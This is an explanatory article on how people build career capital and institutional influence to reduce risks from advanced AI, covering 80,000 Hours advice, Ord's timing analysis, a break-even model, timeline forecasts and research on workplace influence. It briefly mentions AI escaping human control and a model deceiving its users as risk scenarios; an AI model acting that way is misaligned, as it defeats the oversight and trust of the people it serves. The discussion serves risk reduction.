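# Building career capital and institutional influence to reduce risks from advanced AI

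## What the indirect route is and where it came from

Building career capital and institutional influence is a strategy for people who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) but do not start by working on those risks. For example, a machine learning graduate might take a junior job in a congressional office, where she answers phones, drafts letters to constituents and rarely works on AI. She hopes to learn how Congress works, earn the trust of people there, and be available some years later when a committee writes a law on AI.

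The alternative to the indirect route is direct work, which means trying to reduce the risk now, by doing safety research or drafting a safety rule. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of Daniel Ziegler in *Career capital* (2026). Ziegler left college knowing how to code, asked a leading researcher at the AI company OpenAI how to enter the field, and studied for six weeks with a housemate. He then took an engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. The two routes overlap, since Ziegler's job also gave him skills and a reputation, and a congressional staffer may work on an AI bill in her first year. They differ in whether a person is counting on results now or on a better position later.

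### Why the route leads to governments and AI companies

People take either route because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, who founded the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), described several ways this might happen. A system far more capable than any human could escape human control. This is more likely if developers believe they are in a winner-take-all race, because they then have a reason to cut corners on safety. Less capable AI could also do great harm, by making accidental nuclear war more likely or by giving a dictatorship the surveillance it needs to stay in power. Dafoe acknowledged that critics think the loss-of-control scenario relies on overconfident assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, but the other dangers do not depend on that scenario. Todd, in an interview with Qureshi (2026),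 still ranked loss of control as probably the most important and neglected risk, and added that a single company might one day command an AI workforce larger than the entire human workforce.

The technology in question is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), defined it as AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

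Few organisations are in a position to build such a system or to stop one. *AI policy in the US government* (80,000 Hours, 2026) argues for working in Washington on the grounds that the federal government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the AI chip supply chain. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed that many of the decisive choices would be made by technology and security officials in the US, China and a few other places, by AI firms with very large computing resources, and perhaps by a few chip companies. His examples of AI firms were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests how hard it is to pick the right employer years ahead.

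### Career capital

80,000 Hours uses the term for anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later, and Todd's article divides it into five components:

- **Skills and knowledge**, which Todd calls the most important part.
- **Connections**: future collaborators, mentors, influential people and links to new fields.
- **Credentials**: whatever proves the skills to an employer. A law degree counts, and so does a reference, a good blog or a record of past achievements.
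- **Character**: integrity, judgement and the other traits that make people trust someone, and that decide whether she will do the right thing when the stakes are high.
- **Runway**: how long she could live comfortably with no income, which makes it easier to take risks or change career.

Character differs from the other four items on the list because a job can weaken it. Colleagues and incentives shape character for better or worse, so a job that adds to the other four may still leave a person less fit to hold power. The effective altruism movement's wiki entry *Career capital*, last edited in 2022, lists the other four but omits character.

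The concept of career capital is easy to stretch to justify any respectable job. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?*, a criticism from within effective altruism, objects to its use as a catch-all answer and defines capital by the career goal it serves. On that definition, whether a job builds good career capital depends on the goal. Friendships with Republican committee staff, for example, are very useful for writing export controls but of little use for training safer models.

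Academics who study careers had the idea earlier. According to *The Intelligent Careers Framework*, a review of 179 articles, Michael Arthur and colleagues proposed in 1995 that workers should develop three "ways of knowing": why they work, how to do the work, and whom they know. By 1999, Arthur and two co-authors were calling these career capital. 80,000 Hours credits the term to a later popular book, *So Good They Can't Ignore You*. The academics focused mostly on how people stay mobile and employable, and they left out money, whereas 80,000 Hours includes savings and judges career capital by what it lets a person do for others.

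### From capital to lower risk

The strategy has five steps: building career capital, getting a post, gaining a say in decisions, using that say, and lowering the risk as a result. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

The graduate first has to build career capital that the next employer wants. Todd tells of Lauren Kuhns, who finished a psychology PhD despite her doubts and then found that it did little to get her the jobs she was interested in. Next, the graduate has to use that capital to get a post near the decisions that matter before someone makes them. Much of this is outside the graduate's control, including which party holds power. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) uses a very simple model to estimate that the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, though most never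 reach it.

Institutional influence, the ability to change what an organisation decides, comes partly from formal authority and partly from being trusted and consulted. Politicians have no time to master every subject, so they rely on people they know. Junior staff can therefore have more influence than their titles suggest, while senior people whom nobody consults can have less. Dafoe likewise concluded, from the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, that experts need trusted access to the people with power "in the room".

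Then she has to use her influence, and the chance to do so may be brief. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who starts learning the subject when such a crisis begins is too late. She also has to keep her original goals after years among people with other priorities, and be willing to lose standing that took those years to earn. Using influence often means stopping a policy that would do unintended harm. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had done good this way more often than by starting good policies.

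The last link could fail even if all the others held. Muehlhauser raised a similar concern, which he called "sign uncertainty". For many plausible goals, nobody could be sure whether achieving them would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might make AI safer, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. A well-intentioned law may also miss the problem because the problem has changed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving up deaths.

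This link differs from the rest because it determines whether the expected benefit is positive or negative. Let *p* be the chance that the first four links hold, so that the graduate uses real influence on an important decision. Let *q* be the chance that her influence then lowers the risk, and suppose that the help or harm would be of equal size, *V*. The expected benefit is *pqV* − *p*(1 − *q*)*V*, or *pV*(2*q* − 1). If each of the first four links has an even chance once the previous one has held, *p* is one in sixteen. A large enough *V* can make up for that low chance, which is how 80,000 Hours defends a path that it admits has a significant chance of achieving little. But if *q* is below one half, the expected benefit is negative, and increasing *p* or *V* increases the expected harm.

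In Muehlhauser's favourite precedent, expertise led to access to policymakers, then to a law, and then to fewer loose nuclear weapons. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, Ash Carter and other experts wrote a report on the security of its nuclear arsenal, funded by private foundations. The president of one of them, Carnegie, arranged for the experts to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law that the two senators introduced, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. But Muehlhauser notes in a footnote that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Even in this well-documented success, then, Carter's counterfactual effect (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him) is unclear.

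### How the advice arose

The advice developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good. Todd met the philosopher Toby Ord in 2009, while an undergraduate, and says the meeting shaped his whole career. He later co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the number of hours in an average working life. According to the Hoover Institution, by 2026 the nonprofit had reached millions of people and helped more than 3,000 find careers tackling what it considers the world's most pressing problems.

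At first the organisation recommended that people who were unsure of their path build flexible career capital, meaning skills and credentials that are useful in many jobs. It later put less weight on flexibility and more on what the highest-impact jobs require.

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, applied the idea to AI in about 2017. His *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* argued that since nobody yet knew where the best final post would be, people should build capital, take openings as they came, and aim for the highest relevant position in a government or a major AI company. He pointed out that OpenAI had not existed two years earlier. 80,000 Hours followed in 2019 with a long article on US policy, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, which announced that the organization had hired a specialist to advise people on these careers.

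Money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a main funder of work on AI risk. It had been making grants on AI governance since about 2015 but struggled to find enough good ones, partly because few people had both concern about AI risk and relevant experience. It therefore paid for scholarships, career advice and professional networks, and set up a policy fellowship that helps people into temporary posts in government or think tanks.

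Muehlhauser stated the strategy most plainly in a 2021 essay. He suggested building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service while continuing to study the problem, then using that credibility once it is clearer what to do. Brundage had a different reason for building flexible capital, which was that he did not know which post would matter. That is a sensible response to his uncertainty, but Muehlhauser was unsure which policies would help, and capital alone does not resolve that. His strategy works only if people find out what would help before the decisions are made, and he conceded that several people, himself included, had spent years trying without much to show for it. By November 2024 he was more encouraged. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, such as export controls on chips and companies' own safety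 policies, to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. He is well placed to know, though he is also judging a strategy that he recommended and funded.

The advice also covered jobs at AI companies. Brundage had already listed safety and policy jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, and a 2023 review by 80,000 Hours added management posts and board seats. Dafoe is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page. 80,000 Hours is warier of jobs at AI companies than of jobs in government. Its *Which jobs best advance your career?* calls a job at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models, "a more difficult question", because the work may speed up the risks the employee wants to reduce.

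### What 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to policy now

The 80,000 Hours guide *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025 and since updated, advises people entering US policy to put career capital ahead of working on AI, and warns them against looking only at AI jobs. An intern in Congress will not specialise in AI risk, but may gain more from the contacts, the credential and the unwritten knowledge of how things get done than from an AI job without them. The guide suggests that people judge a job by who they will meet, what they will learn, which skills they will practise and how much its name will count afterwards. They can later "cash out" by moving to a job with more direct effect.

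This is a little at odds with Todd's advice to skip generic preparation and do something as close as possible to the real work. The two are compatible if the real work of policy is getting things through an institution, whatever the subject, since people can learn that in a congressional office but usually not from a second degree. Todd's example is Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, who entered policy through a fellowship and was working on Senate committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19 in under two years. Her case shows that a fast route exists but not how common it is, since career advisers naturally write about the people for whom their advice worked.

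80,000 Hours also makes an exception for urgency, advising anyone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years to turn to AI sooner while still building some capital. Working in Congress remains attractive even then, because a strong performer can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. But an intern who starts at the end of 2026 would reach that role in 2028 or 2029, and in May 2026 Todd cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028.

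## When to invest in influence and when to act

The intern who starts in Congress at the end of 2026 is betting that Congress won't settle the rules for advanced AI before she is senior enough to affect them. She may still be too junior if it settles them in 2028, but if it does so in 2036, she could be running a committee's staff, and her years of unrelated work will look worthwhile. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out a general way of thinking about such bets. He asked how much more or less valuable an hour of work on existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) is when done early.

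### Ord's five factors

Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She made no error given what she knew, but the same effort would have achieved more later, with better information.

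The other four factors favour doing certain things early:

- **Course setting** is working out what to aim for. A movement that trains the wrong kind of specialist loses more the longer it carries on.
- **Self-improvement** pays most at the start of a career, when there are more years left in which to use it. Ord puts political influence here, next to education and better time management, but only if the gain lasts and takes little effort to keep up.
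- **Growth** is work that produces more money or more workers later. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could well bring in a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.
- **Serial depth** matters when one stage has to wait for another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

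Political influence is a strong option because it also resists nearsightedness. Like money, it can be used for whichever final step turns out to matter. A researcher who bet on the wrong safety technique may have to start again, while a trusted Senate aide can move from biosecurity to computer chips and keep most of her standing. But Ord's condition about upkeep is harder to meet, because influence loses more of its value when the people in charge change than when the problem does. Contacts leave office, and parties lose their majorities.

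The argument also depends on having enough time before the risk arrives. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project drew on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Over that span, he found it "quite plausible" that specific research was less than a tenth as valuable if done immediately rather than later, and that work on growth or direction was ten times as valuable if done early. These were guesses, and he allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building a movement, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

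Twelve years have passed since Ord's 2014 estimate. As of March 2026, his median date for transformative AI is 2038, almost exactly the early end of the range he gave then, though the two figures refer to slightly different milestones. About half the time he expected has passed, and by his own reasoning direct work should now take a larger share of the effort.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. A graduate can do direct work worth 1 unit a year, starting now. Or she can invest for *k* years, producing nothing, and then produce *m* units a year. At the end of every year there is a chance *h* that transformative AI arrives and ends the opportunity on either route. There is also a chance *d* each year that the investor stops pursuing the aim, perhaps through value drift, meaning a change in her goals that her earlier self would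 not have endorsed. Let *q* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*), the chance that she gets through a year with both the opportunity and her purpose intact. (This is a different *q* from the one in the earlier formula.)

Direct work is worth 1 in the first year, 1 − *h* on average in the second, (1 − *h*)² in the third and so on, which adds up to 1/*h*. The investor's first productive year is worth *m* × *qᵏ*, and her whole career adds up to *m* × *qᵏ* / (1 − *q*). Investing therefore wins if

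*m* > (1 − *q*) / (*h* × *qᵏ*)

With four years of investment and a 5% yearly chance of drift, she needs to become about 2.7 times as productive if *h* is 10%, and about 4.5 times if *h* is 25%. If *h* stays at 10% a year, there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within about six and a half years, or within about two and a half years if it stays at 25%.

| Years spent investing | *m* needed: *h* = 10%, *d* = 5% | *h* = 25%, *d* = 5% | *h* = 10%, no drift | *h* = 25%, no drift |
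|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34 | 2.9 | 18 |

Short investments are fairly safe at either value of *h*, while ten-year ones are reasonable at one and nearly hopeless at the other. Drift matters more than a 5% figure might suggest, partly because in this model only the investor drifts, and she can do so even after getting the post. If direct workers drift just as often, the four-year thresholds fall to 1.9 and 3.9. The assumption that they never drift also makes the four-year threshold rise again as *h* falls below about 8% a year, because direct workers then have decades to keep producing while investors drop out.

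In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position could do perhaps 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate. As a value of *m*, either figure exceeds the ten-year threshold at *h* = 10%, and the higher one exceeds it even at 25%. But *m* has to be an average over everyone who tries, including those who never rise. If one person in ten reaches a post worth 50 units a year and the other nine end up worth 1 unit each, *m* is only 5.9, too low for the ten-year plan even at *h* = 10%.

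In a podcast interview the same month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd made a similar calculation about a much smaller investment. He said that if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, she makes up the lost time in roughly four or five years, so the training is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly generous, because if she produces nothing while training, she needs five working years to make up the loss, or six years in all. To come out ahead within a strict five-year horizon, the training has to raise her productivity by more than 25%. Todd's broader point still holds, since he thinks many people can improve by much more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

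The model understates the value of direct work by ignoring that people who do it also learn, as Daniel Ziegler did at OpenAI. If the direct worker's output doubles after four years, the investor needs a multiple of 4.5 at *h* = 10% and 5.9 at *h* = 25%. The model can equally understate the value of investing, because the investor may do some good while she builds her position. If she manages half a unit a year, say by improving an AI bill as a junior staffer, the original thresholds drop to 2.3 and 3.0. A graduate choosing between two jobs should therefore compare how much each teaches and how much good it does along the way, whether it is labelled direct work or investment.

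If *h* is constant, investing compares with acting in the same way even when influence matters most in the last few years before transformative AI, when governments and companies make the biggest decisions. Every year that begins without transformative AI is equally likely to be one of those last few, so the extra weight raises the value of both routes in the same proportion.

How the years are weighted matters to someone who has some idea of when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose it is certain to arrive at the end of year ten, and the investor's chance of drift is still 5% a year. If all ten years count equally, a four-year investment has to multiply her output by 2.3 to break even. If only the last two years count, 1.5 is enough, because the years she gave up would not have counted. If AI arrives at the end of year three, no multiple is enough, because she would still be investing.

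### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree widely about *h*. In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030 (quoted in Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*). The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Asked in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, put that date at 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives about a one in five chance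 by 2039.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition. It requires a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A looser definition would give earlier dates.

There is also reason to distrust the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics,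 by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 94% by that September. Yet most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not have much effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters a lot for career planning because transformative AI means a change in the world, which seems to lag well behind the test scores.

Knowing when AGI will arrive would not settle *h*, the chance that the opportunity to help ends. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that people should ask which years will be most important for their own impact. For someone focused on AI, these are probably the years just before and after AGI, but if the change is slow, there could be useful work for 10 or 15 years afterwards. He suggested that everyone plan over at least five to ten years.

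In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd described three scenarios. AI could automate AI research within a couple of years, leading to AGI around 2028 to 2030. Bottlenecks could delay that automation until the early 2030s. Or progress could stall for decades because more computing power becomes too expensive. Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario will happen, since the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd's counterexample is a student who may not have graduated by 2029 and would be far more useful a few years later.

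His compromise is to plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest one. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage of the work falls, and he puts the best year where the two curves cross. The product of the two actually peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is shrinking. Someone whose ability grows by 30% a year while leverage falls by 15% should keep investing, which is often the case at 23 but seldom at 50. Todd reaches a similar conclusion and advises younger people to lean towards the medium-term scenarios and established people to concentrate on the short-term ones.

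He says, though, that people can move into work on AI risk in a matter of months. He advises them to take a crash course, pick a broad type of work, and ask people at organisations that do it what would make them a strong candidate in three months. They should then apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and finish a small project to show employers. He admits that many of these jobs are very competitive, and suggests that anyone who gets no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or on a different cause. For many readers, then, it makes sense to try direct work first and fall back on building career capital, because a few months of applications is a small commitment and shows them how much more capital they need.

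Ord defends slower plans in *Broad Timelines*, where he objects to choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree, and most are individually unsure, so he thinks the right response is a wide probability distribution. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading voice for short timelines, has a distribution that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance by then. His median is 2030, with a one in ten chance of a date beyond about 2050.

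If the probability distribution over AI timelines is wide, investments that take five years or more can still be worthwhile. Ord's examples include finishing a PhD, founding an organisation, building a research field and rising within a large organisation or government. He also considers writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He estimates a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, he guesses that a plan whose benefits come in five to ten years will remain the best one about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

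The 80% figure suits a book better than a government career. A book does much of its good in a burst, but an official's influence adds up year by year, so transformative AI in year seven would cut short a career that became influential only in year five. Ord also gives a reason against waiting, which is that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This makes early direct work more valuable, sometimes by more than the risk of being late does. In the break-even model, if a unit of work loses 10% of its value each year as others enter the field, the four-year threshold at *h* = 10% rises from 2.7 to 3.5.

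*Policy career planning*, an essay from August 2026, argues for acting much sooner. It expects AI to be able to take over AI research in perhaps four years and possibly one, and it argues that most of a person's career impact comes from a few brief openings. It says that spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane". Its main example is March 2020, when years of pandemic preparation suddenly mattered and some of the most effective people happened to be well placed and quick. It reports many cases of people going from knowing very little to being a top expert in a narrow policy question within 12 months, but doesn't count those who tried and failed. The essay still leaves room for building career capital, since it advises doing useful policy work now while keeping the relationships and freedom needed to act in a crisis, and relationships are career capital. It rejects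 long preparation away from policy work, but not the whole indirect route.

The two essays differ most on how often to change plans. *Policy career planning* recommends planning a few months at a time, while Ord advises spending less time on daily AI news. Recent forecasts give some support to Ord. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. Someone who changed careers with every revision would have gone back and forth without building much career capital.

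### Which capital to build

80,000 Hours prominently recommended management consulting when it still favoured flexible career capital, but later backed away. In its 2017 annual review, it listed promoting prestigious corporate jobs too much among its likely mistakes. It explained that the best posts usually require specialised knowledge, while consultants it knew had instead learned about sewage companies and IT systems at Japanese banks. It guessed that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better, such as a research job at a think tank, a post in Congress or a graduate degree in machine learning. It judged consulting clearly better than a job at a good nonprofit only for savings, and rated investment banking, corporate law and MBAs below consulting.

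Its evidence was informal. Over seven years, it had watched people it advised take corporate jobs and then come back. They did not seem to be ahead of those who had worked on important problems throughout, or obviously behind them, though the two groups may have differed from the start. It made an exception for people who want hands-on, practical roles in government, saying that consulting is more useful for them.

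Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, argued in 2019 that effective altruists had gone too far in steering new graduates into a small set of jobs at the movement's own organisations. He thought most of them would do better to spend their first few years building career capital elsewhere. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become worth more to an employer than she costs, and could be over ten times as valuable after some years of experience. He argued that she would find better mentors outside the movement and meet people whom nobody else in it knew, and that a movement with senior people in many fields could use openings it had not foreseen. He gave politics as an example of what narrow advice misses, since it had become a recommended path only in the previous few years. Ngo acknowledged that many of his claims were unsubstantiated, and he warned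 against accumulating credentials without ever using them.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ngo agreed that a top think tank is an excellent first job, but pointed out that few such jobs exist and that new graduates rarely get them. The dispute is mainly about people who don't get those jobs.

Both sides also admired Jason Matheny. He worked at Oxford University and the World Bank before joining IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for US intelligence, and later became its director, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became head of the research organisation RAND in July 2022. Ngo cited Matheny's networks, credentials and knowledge of US politics as evidence that career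 capital is more than skill. An 80,000 Hours adviser replied that these were so valuable because they were in intelligence, national security and new technology. She argued that a career in consulting or corporate law would also have brought him impressive contacts, but that he could not have founded CSET with them.

She is probably right about the contacts, but Matheny's education fits Ngo's view better. CSET's *Jason Matheny* lists a doctorate in applied economics, a master's in public health and an MBA, none of them a specialist qualification in AI or security. Yet by 2016 he was co-leading the White House's strategic plan for AI research. His path suggests that a broad start can work if the later jobs are close to important decisions, though he is a single success story.

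The choice also depends on timelines. Specialist capital is quicker to use, so it suits anyone who expects the decisions soon, but more of it may become outdated over a longer wait. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, different companies may lead in AI, and export controls may have led China to build a strong chip industry. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less attracted to plans built around today's conditions, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. A graduate planning for 2035 should therefore put more weight on skills and a reputation for good judgement, which would survive a change of government, than on closeness to one administration.

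### Dividing the work between people

One person can hedge only a little between short and long AI timelines. A half-finished PhD is worth far less than half as much as a finished one, and an official who keeps leaving for short AI projects is unlikely to rise. A group can hedge better by having some members work as if transformative AI will arrive in 2028 while others prepare for 2040. Even people who think the early scenario matters most have a reason to want this split, because the hundredth person drafting emergency plans adds less than the first.

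Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are now betting on advanced AI arriving early, rather than just hedging against it. He is not certain, since nobody can see all the work being done, but he notices many more pleas for projects aimed at very short timelines. The movement's main source of career advice, 80,000 Hours (2025), has certainly moved that way, announcing that it would concentrate on helping the transition to AGI go well.

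Whether this is a mistake depends on whose effort one counts. Ord himself thinks that governments, academics and the rest of the world do too little to prepare for an early arrival. If he is right, a small community that leans heavily towards short timelines may be correcting for that neglect. But few people outside the community will spend ten years building influence specifically to reduce the risks from AI, so if the community does not do it, probably nobody will.

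Todd suggests the obvious division, in which established people take the urgent work and students prepare for later, but nobody assigns these roles. People read the same essays and forecasts and tend to make the same choices, the herding Ngo worried about in 2019. If people do spread their bets, many will spend years preparing for a date that turns out to be wrong. Ngo thought few would take that risk in a community that ranks its members by how much good they have done. He wanted the community to tell those who took it explicitly that they would still be welcome if their bet failed.

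## How standing is earned, and how earning it changes people

A new staffer in a congressional office has almost no say in what the office does about AI. She sees bills only when everyone else does, and nobody asks her whom to hire. That changes as the people above her find that she does reliable work and fits in. The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a theory of this process in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). The theory explains why building standing first can work, and why people who do so may never use the standing they build.

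### Earning trust and spending it

According to Hollander, each member of a group has a stock of goodwill with the others, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. He defined it by how far she can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes her. She gains credit early on by meeting those expectations and by being good at the group's work. Being likeable or having status elsewhere also helps. She loses credit by doing poor work and by visibly departing from what the group expects. If she has none left, the others push her out, or at least stop thinking of her as one of them.

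In the congressional office, the staffer might spend a year answering letters on time and writing memos the way the senator likes them. The chief of staff stops checking her work and starts sending her drafts, including an AI bill that can still change. She joins meetings with the companies it would affect and helps choose the next junior hire. Then she points out that the bill ignores models that companies use only internally, after the senator has told his colleagues the text is final. He may fix the bill, but he will remember that she made trouble, and she may see the next draft later than she saw this one.

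Hollander thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same offence, which is a good argument for building standing first. But promotion brings new expectations that allow less deviation. A legislative director might persuade a whole office to take AI risk seriously, yet a single public disagreement with the senator could get her fired, because loyalty is part of her job. Hollander added that leaders who depart from their role probably need the group to believe they sincerely want to belong. Colleagues will forgive the director less if they suspect she is there mainly for an outside cause.

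Saving up credit indefinitely is also risky, because a leader who stays cautious can lose status where people expect leaders to bring new ideas.

The 1958 paper was theoretical, but Hollander tested the idea in 1960 on small groups of students. An accomplice who was nearly always right about the group's task also broke its agreed procedures, either from the start or only later. The students took his advice more readily if he had followed the rules first. A 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues suggests that people can also have some influence without conforming first. Two accomplices in each group of six called blue slides green every time. The other four members then called the slides green about 8% of the time, which almost never happened in groups without accomplices.

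These were short sessions about trivial matters, so they are weak evidence about careers, but they suggest that early conformity is helpful and not essential. A critic who repeats the same unwelcome warning for years can also shift opinion, though probably without seeing the drafts.

### Getting an issue heard

A staffer who has earned credit still has to decide what to use it for. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford's *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993) addresses that problem with a theory of "issue selling", which is how middle managers get their bosses to notice an issue. In their theory, a manager weighs the chance of success against the risk to her image, then decides how to present the issue and whom to involve.

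Later studies asked managers about their experience. In *Reading the wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues found that the most common signs of a good moment were top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Their *Moves that matter* (2001) examined 82 accounts of issue selling and found that packaging, timing and involving other people were important. The accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. They show what managers believe works, which may differ from what actually works.

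The theory predicts that people worried about AI risk will often describe it in terms of what their listeners already care about. A safety researcher who thinks a model may be deceiving its users will describe the problem as one of reliability, find an ally on the product team, and raise it before the launch date is fixed. She will also tend to speak up under a boss who listens and keep quiet under one who doesn't, even though the second boss needs the warning more. The framing can also affect what people do about the problem. A Senate staffer who presents the danger of losing control of AI as a danger from China may get a hearing, but the result may be a bill to build AI faster.

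In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described employees who live with this kind of tension for years because they are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may be at odds with its culture. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* (2026) gives the example of Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company whose advertisements showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. Jackson first rehearsed her objection with trusted colleagues in another department. When she took it to the advertising group, the company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour.

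Jackson's company had its own reason to listen, since the advertisements were alienating customers. It is harder for an employee to persuade an AI company to delay a profitable model.

Tempered radicals often work through small wins, which are modest, low-risk changes that show how much more the organisation would accept. A staffer might first get a reporting requirement into an AI bill, then a better definition of which models it covers. Glessmer (2025) explains in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995) on "Tempered radicalism"* that this approach brings change slowly, and that someone who only takes the openings she is offered can lose sight of the larger problem. The staffer might, for example, win many reporting requirements while the government still has no way to stop a dangerous system.

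Meyerson (2004) reports that the research on tempered radicals began with 30 interviews, followed by interviews with 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. But interviews inside companies mostly miss people who have already quit, and a person who has given up on change is unlikely to call herself a change agent. The research is therefore better evidence of how people last in this position than of how many do.

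Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for a member who dislikes what an organisation is doing. She can exit, or she can use voice, which means pressing for change from within. Voice carries more weight when managers believe that she might leave and that they would miss her. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty delays their departure, which gives them more time to press for change.

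On this theory, a machine learning researcher with rare skills can push much harder than a policy assistant whom the company could replace in a month. The theory also predicts that a wave of resignations over safety will weaken the critics who remain, unless the publicity makes up for their loss.

Hirschman also saw a difficulty with harms that people can't escape by leaving. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but an employee who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. The worse the company behaves, the stronger her reason to stay and limit the damage. That can be a good reason, but it can also keep her there long after she has stopped making a difference.

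### What connections are worth

The cleanest evidence on the value of political connections comes from lobbyists. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) examined how lobbyists' revenue changed when a US senator they had once worked for left office. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about Congress, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection. Revenue fell by 24% and stayed down. In the working paper, the fall was larger when the senator had held more powerful committee seats.

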